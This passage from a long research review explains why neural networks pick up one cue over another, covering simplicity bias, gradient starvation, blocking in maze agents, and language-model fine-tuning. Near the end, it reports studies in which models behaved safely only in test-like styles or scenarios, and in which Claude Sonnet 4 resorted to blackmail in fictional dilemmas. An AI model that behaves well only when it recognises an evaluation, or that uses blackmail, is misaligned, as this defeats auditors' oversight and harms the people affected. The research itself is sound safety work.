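The shared term in these equations resembles the prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which also depends on all the cues present. The two are the same for a linear network trained on squared error. Qiao notes that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is the delta rule, which engineers had published in 1960, and that gradient descent on squared error produces it. Most classifiers differ from a linear network trained on squared error in at least three ways.

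In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, learning stops when the cues' total strength reaches λ. Cross-entropy loss has no such endpoint. Its gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so a cue starved of gradient keeps gaining strength slowly unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, stops it.

Deep networks also have to learn to detect their cues. A rat can already hear the noise when Kamin's experiment begins, and the rule gives the noise a fixed salience. A network starts with pixels or bits, and if the gradient is too small, it may never learn to detect a complex cue. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with bit strings, even complex readouts could barely recover the hard cue from a network that wasn't using it.

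Finally, examples in which A is wrong produce a large gradient (last row of the table above), which should help the network learn B. This may be why a few contrary levels helped so much in CoinRun. But a large network can also reduce the loss by memorizing those examples, as Shah, Tamuly and colleagues' networks seem to have done.

Gradient starvation is also not the only explanation for simplicity bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that the conditions in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory are hard to interpret. They studied which cues a network uses at the end of training instead of which it learns first. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, they proved that if a single cut-off on one cue separates the classes, a network whose training converges will use only that cue, however many complex cues are available. The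 proof assumes that the cues vary independently within each class. Their definition of simplicity bias also includes the control, because it requires that a second network can classify accurately from whatever the first one ignores.

Scimeca and colleagues suggest that simple cues dominate because far more settings of a network's weights produce a network that relies on them. Training would then be likely to reach such a setting wherever it started. This can't be the whole explanation for the coloured digits, because Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks on the same data with a different penalty, and those networks used shape.

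### How the choice changes with more data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will move from a simple cue to a complex one. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. Shape costs 900 bits more at the start but saves 0.3 bits on every example, so it becomes cheaper after 3,000 examples.

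To estimate how hard a rule is to learn, they trained networks on data in which one cue predicted the label and all the others were shuffled. They then added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had fully learned the cue. By this measure, a cue is simple if a network learns it from few examples. The prediction is based on these single-cue networks, which other studies use as a control.

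The account was tested on handwritten digits with colours and small watermarks. As the amount of training data (N) grew, networks moved from colour to shape when shape was more reliable. In another version, the watermarks helped predict the label in the training data but were unreliable elsewhere, and networks had to learn many patterns to use them. With enough data, networks moved from shape to the watermarks. Limiting the amount of data can therefore sometimes keep a network on the intended cue. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks changed cues gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch.

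If two cues are both right every time, they leave the same number of bits unexplained, so the simpler rule gives the shorter total description no matter how many training examples there are. On this account, the robot would still learn the simpler rule after another million rooms with the red box on the left.

The account may also fit the networks that passed up perfect cues. Their simple cue gave no information about the answer in a tenth of examples, so encoding the labels with it takes an average of 0.1 bits per label. A complex rule that predicts every label removes those bits, but it needs 10 training examples to offset each extra bit in its own description. The single-cue control shows that the networks had enough examples to learn the complex cues, but not that they had enough for the complex cues to give a shorter total description. Nobody knows whether these networks would have switched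 with more data.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, gives a reason for doubt. In more than 50,000 training runs, Paren compared transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of fully connected layers. Each cue was a string of bits. To read it, a network had to learn which half of the bits mattered and compute whether that half contained an odd or even number of ones. Paren made cues less available by lengthening the strings and less predictive by adding random errors.

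Some results agree with the compression account. In one comparison, an 8-bit cue was right 85% of the time, and a second cue varied in length and reliability. Both kinds of network used the better cue in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples.

But more data could also make a transformer learn less. The table shows its accuracy on a single 18-bit cue that was always right, where guessing would score 50%.

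| Training examples | 10,000 training steps: training / test accuracy | Steps in proportion to examples: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer mostly memorized. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it couldn't fit even its training data. Giving it ten times as many steps solved the problem for this cue. For a 22-bit cue, however, a transformer with 240,000 examples reached only 77% on its training data, while one with 24,000 examples and a tenth of the steps reached 90%. Training may not have enough steps to find the rule that takes the fewest bits under the compression account.

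Paren also gave networks one strong cue that was always right and five short cues that were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network generally failed to use the strong cue when it had 10 or more bits. Both had reliably learned a 16-bit cue alone in separate experiments with the same number of examples and a tenth of the steps. This may be strong overshadowing by the weak cues, but they also lengthened the input, which alone could have made the task harder. A better control would keep the extra bits and make them random.

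When Paren replaced the 8,000 examples with an unlimited supply, the MLPs improved and the transformers often got worse. The transformers generally handled unreliable cues better than the MLPs did, but long cues worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not be the only reason for these differences.

### Predicting a proxy before training

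To predict which cue a network will learn, designers could list the cues that agree in the training data, train several small networks on each cue with the others shuffled, and compare how quickly they learn. Hermann and Lampinen propose a check that takes less compute, which is to measure how well a linear readout can recover each cue from an untrained network. In their experiments, the cue that was easiest to recover before training also dominated afterwards.

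The company would train one group of robots in rooms where only colour identified the correct box and another in rooms where only position did. If the second group learned much faster, the company should expect robots trained in the usual rooms to fetch the left-hand box. It would need to use the same architecture and a similar amount of training, since Paren's results changed with both. The prediction would be less certain than one about a classifier, because a robot's early choices affect what it experiences later.

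This kind of prediction works best when one cue is much easier than the other. When two cues are about equally available, chance can decide which one a network learns, as it did for the maze agents, some of which relied on the red colour channel and others on the green. The method also covers only the cues the designers listed. On the face photographs, Scimeca and colleagues' networks classified new pictures almost perfectly when the cues agreed, but ethnicity, gender and age together could not account for this accuracy, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled cue.

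## How earlier training blocks the learning of a new cue

The networks in those experiments encountered both cues from the start of training. But many AI systems are trained in stages, so an agent may already rely on one cue when another appears. Kamin's rats learned almost nothing about a light that was added to a noise they already feared. The nearest equivalent in deep reinforcement learning is Brown and Young's maze experiment, in which most agents trained on one goal and then on another.

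### Two goals in sequence

Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid with randomly placed walls and a goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned 1 point and ended the episode. Every other step subtracted 0.1 points, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. The maze changed every episode, but the object stayed the same for a whole stage of 3 million steps. An agent trained on red crosses could therefore succeed by looking for red, for crosses, or for both.

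Brown and Young used three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which make 12 objects. They trained one agent on each object, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red and black objects. They left out blue goals in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so the results for blue should mirror those for red. The main analysis covers these 12 + 96 = 108 agents. To build a model of the results, they trained another 190 agents with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298.

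In the tests, every agent ran 100 episodes with each of the 276 pairs of objects. Some objects were in a new colour, green, or had one of two new shapes. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. A score of zero means that the agent is as likely to reach the object as to reach nothing. To find how much an agent valued a cue such as red, they averaged the scores of all the red objects.

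### What the agents came to value

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. The agent trained on red crosses valued crosses well above red objects. But the agent trained on red diamonds valued red strongly and diamonds only weakly, so the ranking depended on the shape. Crosses had the most influence of any cue, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least. Training on one cue could also raise or lower the value of another, an effect Brown and Young call feature confusion.

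Agents kept the values they learned in the first stage. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue and diamonds after 3 million steps in mazes that contained neither. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents. They compared agents that had a given cue only in their first goal with agents whose training was the same except that another cue took its place. The first group valued the cue much more. Agents trained on a greater variety of cues also pursued more objects, but most agents left most objects alone, so they had not simply learned to approach any object in the maze.

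When the two goals shared a cue, that cue gained value and the new cue beside it gained little. An agent trained on red diamonds valued red more after it was also trained on red crosses, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

The better evidence for blocking comes from comparing two-stage agents with each other. Of the 96, 40 had first and second goals that shared exactly one cue, and 48 had goals that shared none. New cues ended with much lower values when the goals shared a cue. This comparison is close to the control that psychologists prefer for blocking. An agent that moves from red diamonds to red crosses has had as much training as one that moves from blue diamonds to red crosses, and the cross is new to both, but only the first agent has already learned that red leads to reward.

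The order of the goals also mattered when they shared a cue. Agents often valued crosses much less when crosses belonged to the second goal than when they belonged to the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

The training curves suggest why earlier training blocks the learning of a new cue. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some sequences it did not drop at all, because the new goal had a cue that the agent already pursued. An agent that earns nearly full reward at the start of the second stage can gain little by changing, so it has little opportunity to learn about the new cue.

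### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's values from its sequence of goals alone. Their model, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with 10 numbers, here called weights, and simulates how training would change them. In a simple version, each colour and shape has its own weight, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. The value of an object, v, is the sum of the weights of its colour and its shape. A red cross has the value w(red) + w(cross).
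2. The probability that the agent reaches the object, when the alternative is reaching nothing, is P = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)).
3. Training raises P + τ × h(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P). The quantity h(P), the entropy, is greatest when the agent reaches the object half the time. A larger τ therefore describes an agent that pursues its goal less consistently.
4. Each simulated step changes the weights of the goal's two cues in proportion to (1 − τv) × P × (1 − P). The change is zero when v reaches 1/τ, which is the target value.
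5. The next stage starts from the weights that the previous stage left behind.

Without the entropy term, there would be no target, and the value of the goal would keep rising.

The full version adds a table of numbers, the saliency matrix S, which lets the agent learn faster about some cues than others and lets training on one cue affect the value of another. If φ is a list with a 1 for each cue the goal has and a 0 for each cue it lacks, the goal's value is φ · Sw. Training then moves the weights only in the direction Sᵀφ. If a stage lasts long enough for the goal to reach its target, the result is

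new w = old w + [(1/τ − φ · S old w) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

The numerator is the shortfall, which is how far the goal's value is below the target at the start of the stage. The rest of the formula divides the shortfall among the weights. Geometrically, all the sets of weights that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and training moves the weights to the nearest point on it. Brown and Young therefore describe training in stages as a series of projections, each onto the surface for the current goal.

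When all cues are equally salient and do not affect each other, the formula becomes

change in each of the goal's two weights = (target − current value of the goal) / 2

### A worked example

Suppose every weight starts at zero and the target is 1. An agent first trains on red diamonds. The shortfall is 1, so red and diamond each gain 0.5. The agent then trains on red crosses. A red cross already has a value of 0.5, all of it from red, so the shortfall is only 0.5. Red gains 0.25 and ends at 0.75, and cross ends at 0.25. Diamond stays at 0.5 because diamonds do not appear in the second stage.

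An agent that starts with blue diamonds has no weight on red or cross when the second stage begins. The shortfall is then 1, and red and cross gain 0.5 each.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
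| Red diamond and red cross, mixed | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Training on red diamonds followed by red crosses produces both blocking and persistence. Cross gains half the weight it would after training on blue diamonds, and diamond keeps all the weight it gained. According to the model, this agent would choose a green diamond over a green cross in about 56% of the mazes where it reached either, even though crosses were rewarded last. Reversing the order of the goals swaps the weights of cross and diamond. With blue diamonds and red crosses, the order makes no difference, which matches what Brown and Young observed.

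Equal saliences are unrealistic, but the saliences that Brown and Young fitted to their agents give a similar result. Again with a starting value of zero and a target of 1, cross contributes 0.25 to an object's value after training on red diamonds and 0.65 after training on blue diamonds. In the fitted model, agents learn about crosses roughly twice as fast as about red, yet after training on red diamonds, red still contributes three times as much as cross because it had already gained value.

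Brown and Young note that the model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The target corresponds to λ, and the cues share one shortfall just as conditioned cues share one prediction error. In both, a cue keeps its strength when absent. Training can reduce an old cue's value in the model if the cue appears on a distractor, because choosing the distractor competes with reaching the goal. If the company wanted its robot to stop valuing left-hand boxes, rooms with a single box in the middle might not be enough. It would need rooms where the left-hand box was present but gave no reward.

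### How much the order matters

The model has 57 adjustable settings, which are the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with several altered versions. A memoryless version uses only the last training goal, and an order-blind version uses all the goals but not their order. In another version, training on one cue can't directly affect the value of another.

The loss in the table measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones, including episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A perfect prediction would score zero. All four models add up separate values for colour and shape, and the lowest loss such a model could reach on the full data is 0.125.

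| Version | Loss, all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order-blind | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| No effects between cues | 0.177 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | None |

The memoryless version does much worse than the full model, so an agent's last goal is not enough to predict its choices. But the order-blind version does nearly as well as the full model. When Brown and Young counted only the episodes in which an agent reached one of the two objects, the full model predicted 79.0% of pairs correctly and the order-blind version 78.6%.

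In the last row of the worked example, an agent trains on red diamonds and red crosses in random order, so red earns reward in every maze and each shape in only half of them. Red ends with a weight of 0.67 and each shape with 0.33. Cross therefore has less weight than the 0.50 it gets after earlier training on blue diamonds, even though red had no head start. Some of the weak learning that Brown and Young observed could have happened without blocking, because the agents met red more often than crosses.

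*An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* simulated Kamin's experiment with food instead of shock. A light appeared both alone and with a tone, and the tone appeared only with the light. When the two kinds of trial came in random order, the tone gained some weight at first and then lost it, until the light predicted the food by itself. When the light was trained alone first, the tone gained almost no weight. The tone kept its weight only when the pair was trained first.

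Two results suggest that training order affects agents' preferences. Brown and Young's reversed sequences contained the same two goals and the same amount of training on each, so the difference between them must come from order or chance. The full model also had a clearer advantage over the order-blind version when both were fitted to one-stage agents and then used to predict two-stage agents. One-stage training has no order, so both versions learn essentially the same saliences, and their losses of 0.185 and 0.202 differ because they handle the second stage differently. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not fully capture them.

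Learning a hard feature first also doesn't cancel out the advantage of an easier one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), networks learned an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature accounted for more of the variation in the networks' internal activity, even when the hard feature was trained to completion first, though this narrowed the gap somewhat. These networks had to learn both features, so the result concerns how networks represent them. It might not hold for which feature a network uses when either would be enough.

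### One agent for each sequence

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. This seriously weakens the individual cases, such as the agent that went from red diamonds to red crosses, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could alter a maze agent's preference. Another agent trained on the same sequence might have valued crosses more.

Brown and Young reply that their many sequences serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is a reasonable defence of the averages, which combine dozens of agents, but the 96 two-stage agents are copies of only 12 one-stage agents. If one of the 12 had an unusual preference for red, all eight of its copies would inherit it, so the 96 agents provide less independent evidence than 96 separately trained agents would. Chance is unlikely to explain large differences that appear across many colours and shapes, but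 it could easily explain some of the smaller effects of order.

The agents also all had the same small convolutional network, training algorithm and kind of maze. Brown and Young assume in their model that an object's value is the sum of separate values for its colour and shape. This suits these objects but would not capture a goal such as "red crosses, but no other red objects and no other crosses".

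### Why shape outweighed colour

After training on a yellow line, Langosco and colleagues' agents usually went to a yellow gem instead of a red line, so they seemed to follow colour. Brown and Young attribute their own result to convolutional networks' tendency to favour shape. This can't be a general rule, because Langosco and colleagues' agents were also convolutional, and Hermann and Lampinen found the opposite tendency in two standard convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50.

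The objects are a more likely reason. In the earlier maze, the agents often couldn't see the lines, so shape was a poor cue. Much of the apparent preference for colour came from the channel in which each agent looked for yellow. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use one channel, so they don't overlap as yellow does with red and green. They also drew every object to fit a 16 × 16 pixel square and gave the agent a picture with four times as many pixels as the earlier one.

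The fitted saliences, which indicate how strongly each cue drives the agent's choices in new mazes, also show that shape was not the strongest cue everywhere.

| Cue | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The diamond is a weaker cue than red or blue. If Brown and Young had used only diamonds and similar shapes, they might have reported that colour outweighs shape. The two studies also used different networks. Testing Langosco and colleagues' line and gem in Brown and Young's mazes would help separate the effect of the network from that of the objects, but nobody has yet done this.

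### Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

A network can also learn a second task badly for reasons unrelated to cues. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can overfit their earliest experience and then fail to benefit from later experience. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one condition, they let the agent collect 100 data points and updated its network 100,000 times on those alone before returning to normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

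Nikishin and colleagues then asked whether such agents fail because they collect poor data. They took an agent that performed badly because it made nine updates per step, and gave its stored experience to a new network with random weights. The new network improved quickly, so the data were good enough but the old network could not learn from them. To remedy this, they periodically reset the last layers of the network, or all of it if it was small, and kept the stored experience. On a set of simulated movement tasks, this raised the typical score of one algorithm from 501 to 656 and of another from 569 to 762.

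Loss of plasticity is the more general tendency of networks to become worse at learning new things as training continues. Brown and Young say their findings are consistent with both loss of plasticity and gradient starvation.

Primacy bias or a general loss of plasticity could weaken everything an agent learns in its second stage of training. But neither readily explains why new cues were weaker when the two goals had something in common, since the comparison agents had trained for just as long. They also don't explain why order mattered mainly for those goals. Gradient starvation fits better because it depends on whether the network already responds correctly to the examples it is given. Also, Brown and Young's agents usually mastered the new goal quickly, whereas Nikishin and colleagues' overtrained agent remained bad at its task.

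General loss of plasticity may still have contributed to the difference between two-stage agents and agents trained only on red crosses, because only the two-stage agents had already been trained when they first saw red crosses. An experimenter could test this by giving all the agents another task in which colour doesn't help, such as finding a green cross in mazes that also contain a green ring. An agent that had failed to learn about crosses only because they were redundant should learn this task about as fast as a new agent, while one that had lost plasticity should learn it more slowly, whatever its earlier goals were. Resetting the last layers would be less informative, because it would probably remove the agent's preference for red as well as reverse any loss of plasticity.

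### Other blocking experiments on artificial learners

No published experiment seems to have taken a deep reinforcement learning agent through Kamin's full design. The closest in procedure is a simulation in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, which uses an agent modelled on two brain regions rather than a deep network. The agent searched an open field for a hidden platform. One landmark was present from the start, a second was added after 10 trials, and the first was removed after 20. The agent then took longer to find the platform, so it had learned little about the second landmark.

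This agent learned the value of its actions directly from errors in predicting reward. The simulation also tested another method, in which the agent learns which of its internal signals tend to follow each other and stores this separately from what it knows about reward. Here the cues were boundaries of the field instead of landmarks, and no blocking occurred. Although the reward was already predicted when the second boundary appeared, the agent still learned to associate signals from the new boundary with signals from the old one, so it could use the new one instead when the old one disappeared. People also show blocking with landmarks but not with boundaries. Ruling out ordinary overshadowing in the landmark experiment would require a group trained with both landmarks from the beginning.

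Qiao likewise found that blocking depends on the learning rule. He measured it by

blocking index = 1 − (response to the new cue after blocking / response in the control condition)

which is 0 when earlier training makes no difference and 1 when it prevents all learning. For the memory rules that have no error term, the index is exactly 0. For the rule that corrects errors, the index works out at 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the learning rate and n is the number of earlier trials. After eight trials, it is 0.57 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.996 with a rate of 0.5. In the worked example with equal saliences, cross falls from 0.50 to 0.25, an index of 0.5.

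In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) found both blocking and overshadowing in a recurrent network that learned to predict outcomes but did not choose actions. The network was designed to learn faster when an outcome is surprising, and this dependence on surprise is the condition for blocking.

*A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2026) uses a true deep reinforcement learning agent, but the agent trained on its two cues together. It had to reach an unmarked place using a camera image and a set of numbers giving the goal's distance and direction, either of which was sufficient. When both cues were always present in training, the agent later succeeded in about 56% of trials with the image alone and 39% with the numbers alone, averaged over 10 seeds. When one cue was sometimes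 missing in training, the agent could navigate well with either alone.

Surprisingly, the agent did not rely on the numbers alone, even though they gave the goal's position far more directly than the image did. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest that it learned a solution that combined the two. An agent may also be confused when it loses an input it has always had, so its failures don't prove that it had learned little about the other input.

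### What a closer replication would need

Kamin trained the noise by itself before adding the light. Brown and Young couldn't train red by itself, because every object has a shape. They trained a compound in the first stage instead, and in the worked example red gained only half of the available value. If red had reached the full target of 1 alone, a red cross would have had no shortfall in the second stage, and cross would have gained nothing. Their design should therefore produce weaker blocking than Kamin's.

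An experimenter could come closer to Kamin's design by making shape uninformative in the first stage. Each maze would contain a red object and a black one, with shapes chosen at random, and only the red one would earn reward. The experimenter would leave out crosses so that they would be new later, as Kamin's light was.

| Group | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Red objects of varying shape | Red crosses |
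| Control | Blue objects of varying shape | Red crosses |
| Compound first | Red crosses | Red objects of varying shape |
| Mixed | Both kinds of red object in random order | The same |

All the agents would then choose between a green cross and a green object of a shape they had never seen. The control group would show how much agents normally learn about crosses in the second stage. The other two groups would receive the same mazes as the blocking group in a different order, to test whether red must come first or only needs to appear more often.

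Each group would need many agents trained separately from random weights, because copies of one agent would share its peculiarities. Alternatively, each agent could serve as its own control, as in a design that Fixman and colleagues simulated. The agent would first learn that red objects earn reward, then train on red crosses and blue rings. If red blocks learning about crosses, the agent should value crosses less than rings. Since Brown and Young's agents responded more strongly to crosses than to rings, half the agents should get red rings and blue crosses instead. Otherwise the cross's greater salience could hide the effect.

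## Language models given examples that fit two rules

A language model can learn from examples in two ways. Training changes its weights gradually over many examples, and the changes last. The model can also pick up a pattern at once from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to its weights. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, call these in-weight and in-context learning. When the examples fit two rules, a model may learn one rule from training and the other from a prompt, so each kind of learning needs its own experiments.

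Most of the networks described so far started with random weights. A language model has usually been pretrained to predict words in a large collection of text before it is given an ambiguous task, so it can already detect many cues and may favour some over others.

### Fine-tuning on ambiguous sentences

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how pretraining affects which of two rules a model learns. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, by training them further on specific tasks. In one task, the models sorted sentences into two classes. Training sentences in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Those in the second class had an "-ing" verb somewhere else and no "the". A model could therefore use a linguistic rule about the main verb or a surface rule about the word "the". In the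 test sentences, the two rules gave opposite answers.

The researchers made 20 such tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features. They also fine-tuned the models on each feature alone and left out a model's results for any feature it couldn't learn this way. Each training set had 10,000 sentences. In some versions, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the sentences were contrary examples, which fitted the linguistic rule but not the surface rule.

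| Words of pretraining | Usual choice without contrary examples | Contrary examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface rule | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Surface rule | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface rule | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often the linguistic rule, but not always | Few or none |

Most models could learn the linguistic features in isolation, even after little pretraining, but they needed far more pretraining before they preferred those features to surface ones. Simplicity bias would favour the rule about "the", which requires no grammar, so enough pretraining can apparently overcome that bias. The models made little use of one surface feature, sentence length, but relied heavily on another, whether a sentence was capitalised like a title.

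The comparison is less reliable for the largest amount of pretraining text. Only one model was pretrained on 30 billion words, and its text came from a wider range of sources, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for its preference.

### Training that selects a ready-made policy

Reinforcement learning can also choose between patterns of behaviour that a model already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model to show this. They gave it multiple-choice questions that began with the label A or B and were otherwise identical. They fine-tuned the model on answers from two invented characters. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. Afterwards, the model answered as each character about half the time.

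The researchers then rewarded the model only for correct answers to questions with label A. The model began answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to 0% under label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The model had scored about 65% on these questions before the researchers changed it, so a lack of ability does not explain the failure under label B.

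Their analysis treats the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies. Each policy has a score, and a policy with a higher score gets more weight. When training follows the gradient of average reward,

rate of change of a policy's score = its weight × (its average reward − the mixture's average reward)

The formula uses only rewards from training, so it does nothing to preserve good behaviour outside training. Policies that earn less than the maximum eventually lose all their weight. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two policies earn the maximum, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead.

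Suppose a model follows policy P 30% of the time, Q 20% and R 50%, and that P and Q always earn full reward while R earns none. By the time R has fallen to 1%, the formula gives about 82% for P and 17% for Q. Training has widened P's lead over Q from 10 percentage points to about 65, even though both earn the same reward. If P were "fetch red" and Q were "fetch left", the robot's final goal would depend on which policy was more common when training began.

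A larger version had six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the others. After training on three labels, the model scored about 60% under those and zero under the rest. Another version used years as labels. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved the model's answers for each year in turn, but the model still refused every question labelled 2027.

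The researchers built these failures into the models. The fine-tuning data contained no policy that answered under every label, so reinforcement learning had no such policy to select. The experiments show that training can make a model worse on the same questions, but they give no estimate of how often ordinary training does this.

### Safe behaviour tied to a style or a scenario

*How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a less artificial version of the problem, which IBM researchers presented at a conference in 2026. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. The models learned to use style to decide how to respond, so they behaved safely in test situations but not in others. An auditor who writes formal prompts could therefore pass a model that complies with the same harmful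 request from a user who writes casually. The experimenters could train a second group of models with the styles assigned at random to find out whether style had kept the first group from learning about harm.

A similar problem can arise when developers train a model on scenarios that closely resemble a safety test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4. In the tests, an AI agent faced a fictional dilemma in which it could reach its goal through misconduct such as blackmail. The table gives the average rate of misconduct on three tests.

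| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the test scores but not the results of separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an earlier version of those audits. In the dilemmas, good conduct always appeared in one kind of scenario, so a model could have learned a narrow rule about that scenario or a general one about ethics. The advice data contained no such scenario, so a model trained on it could not score well just by recognizing the test.

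The two kinds of data also differed in other ways. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, so unfamiliar scenarios alone don't explain the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name "Claude" seems to have become a cue for the behaviour that safety training had taught.

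Training a model not to follow misleading cues can have a similar drawback. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested models trained to resist suggested answers in their prompts. The training reduced how often they followed correct suggestions at least as much as how often they followed wrong ones, so they had not learned which suggestions to trust.

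### Predicting which values spread

If training on one value changes others, developers would like to know which ones in advance. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four language models on one value at a time, for 49 of the values, and tested each copy on all 66. The tests were scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. If a is how well a model followed a value before training, from 0 to 1, and a′ is how well it followed it afterwards, then

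transfer = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the model improved, or (a′ − a) / a if it got worse

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives a transfer of 0.5, because training closed half the gap between 0.4 and 1. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives −0.5.

The researchers tried to predict these numbers from how similar the values were. Comparing written descriptions of the values hardly helped, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods used the model's internal activity and reached a correlation of 0.45. One of them represented each value as the difference between the model's average activity for responses that supported the value and for responses that opposed it. No measure of similarity could have done better than about 0.89, because similarity between two values is the same in both directions, while transfer may not be. A developer could use such predictions to decide which side effects to check first, but many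 side effects would still be unexpected.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studied a narrower question and found a more regular pattern. It measured how often a fine-tuned persona appeared in the domain used for training, such as medicine, and in another domain, such as sport. For each pair of domains, the two rates followed roughly the same line across five models after the researchers converted the percentages to positions on a normal curve. The line predicts how far a persona will spread to a domain that someone has already measured.

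### Prompts that explain a behaviour away

Inoculation prompting, a fine-tuning method, produces an effect much like blocking. Developers take training examples that show an unwanted trait, such as writing in capitals, and add an instruction that asks for the trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the model then shows less of the trait when the instruction is absent. The proposed reason is that the instruction already makes the trait likely, so training does less to make the model show it in general. Instructions worked only if their meaning suited the trait.

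*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as a subtraction. Training pushes a model towards a response in proportion to

log(probability in the training data / probability under the model)

Suppose every training answer is in capitals, and the model would write in capitals 1% of the time by default and 50% of the time when the prompt asks for it. The pressure to learn to write in capitals is log(1/0.01), or 4.6, without the instruction and log(1/0.5), or 0.7, with it, a reduction of about 85%. The instruction has the same role as the noise in Kamin's experiment, except that the noise gained its strength during the experiment, while the model had learned to follow instructions beforehand.

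*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that some other prompts brought the trait back. These prompts tended to put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training, and this similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording did. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in one family of models. It suggests that the models had learned the trait but tied it to certain contexts, so a low rate under ordinary prompts can't show that a model never learned it.

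### Ambiguous examples within a prompt

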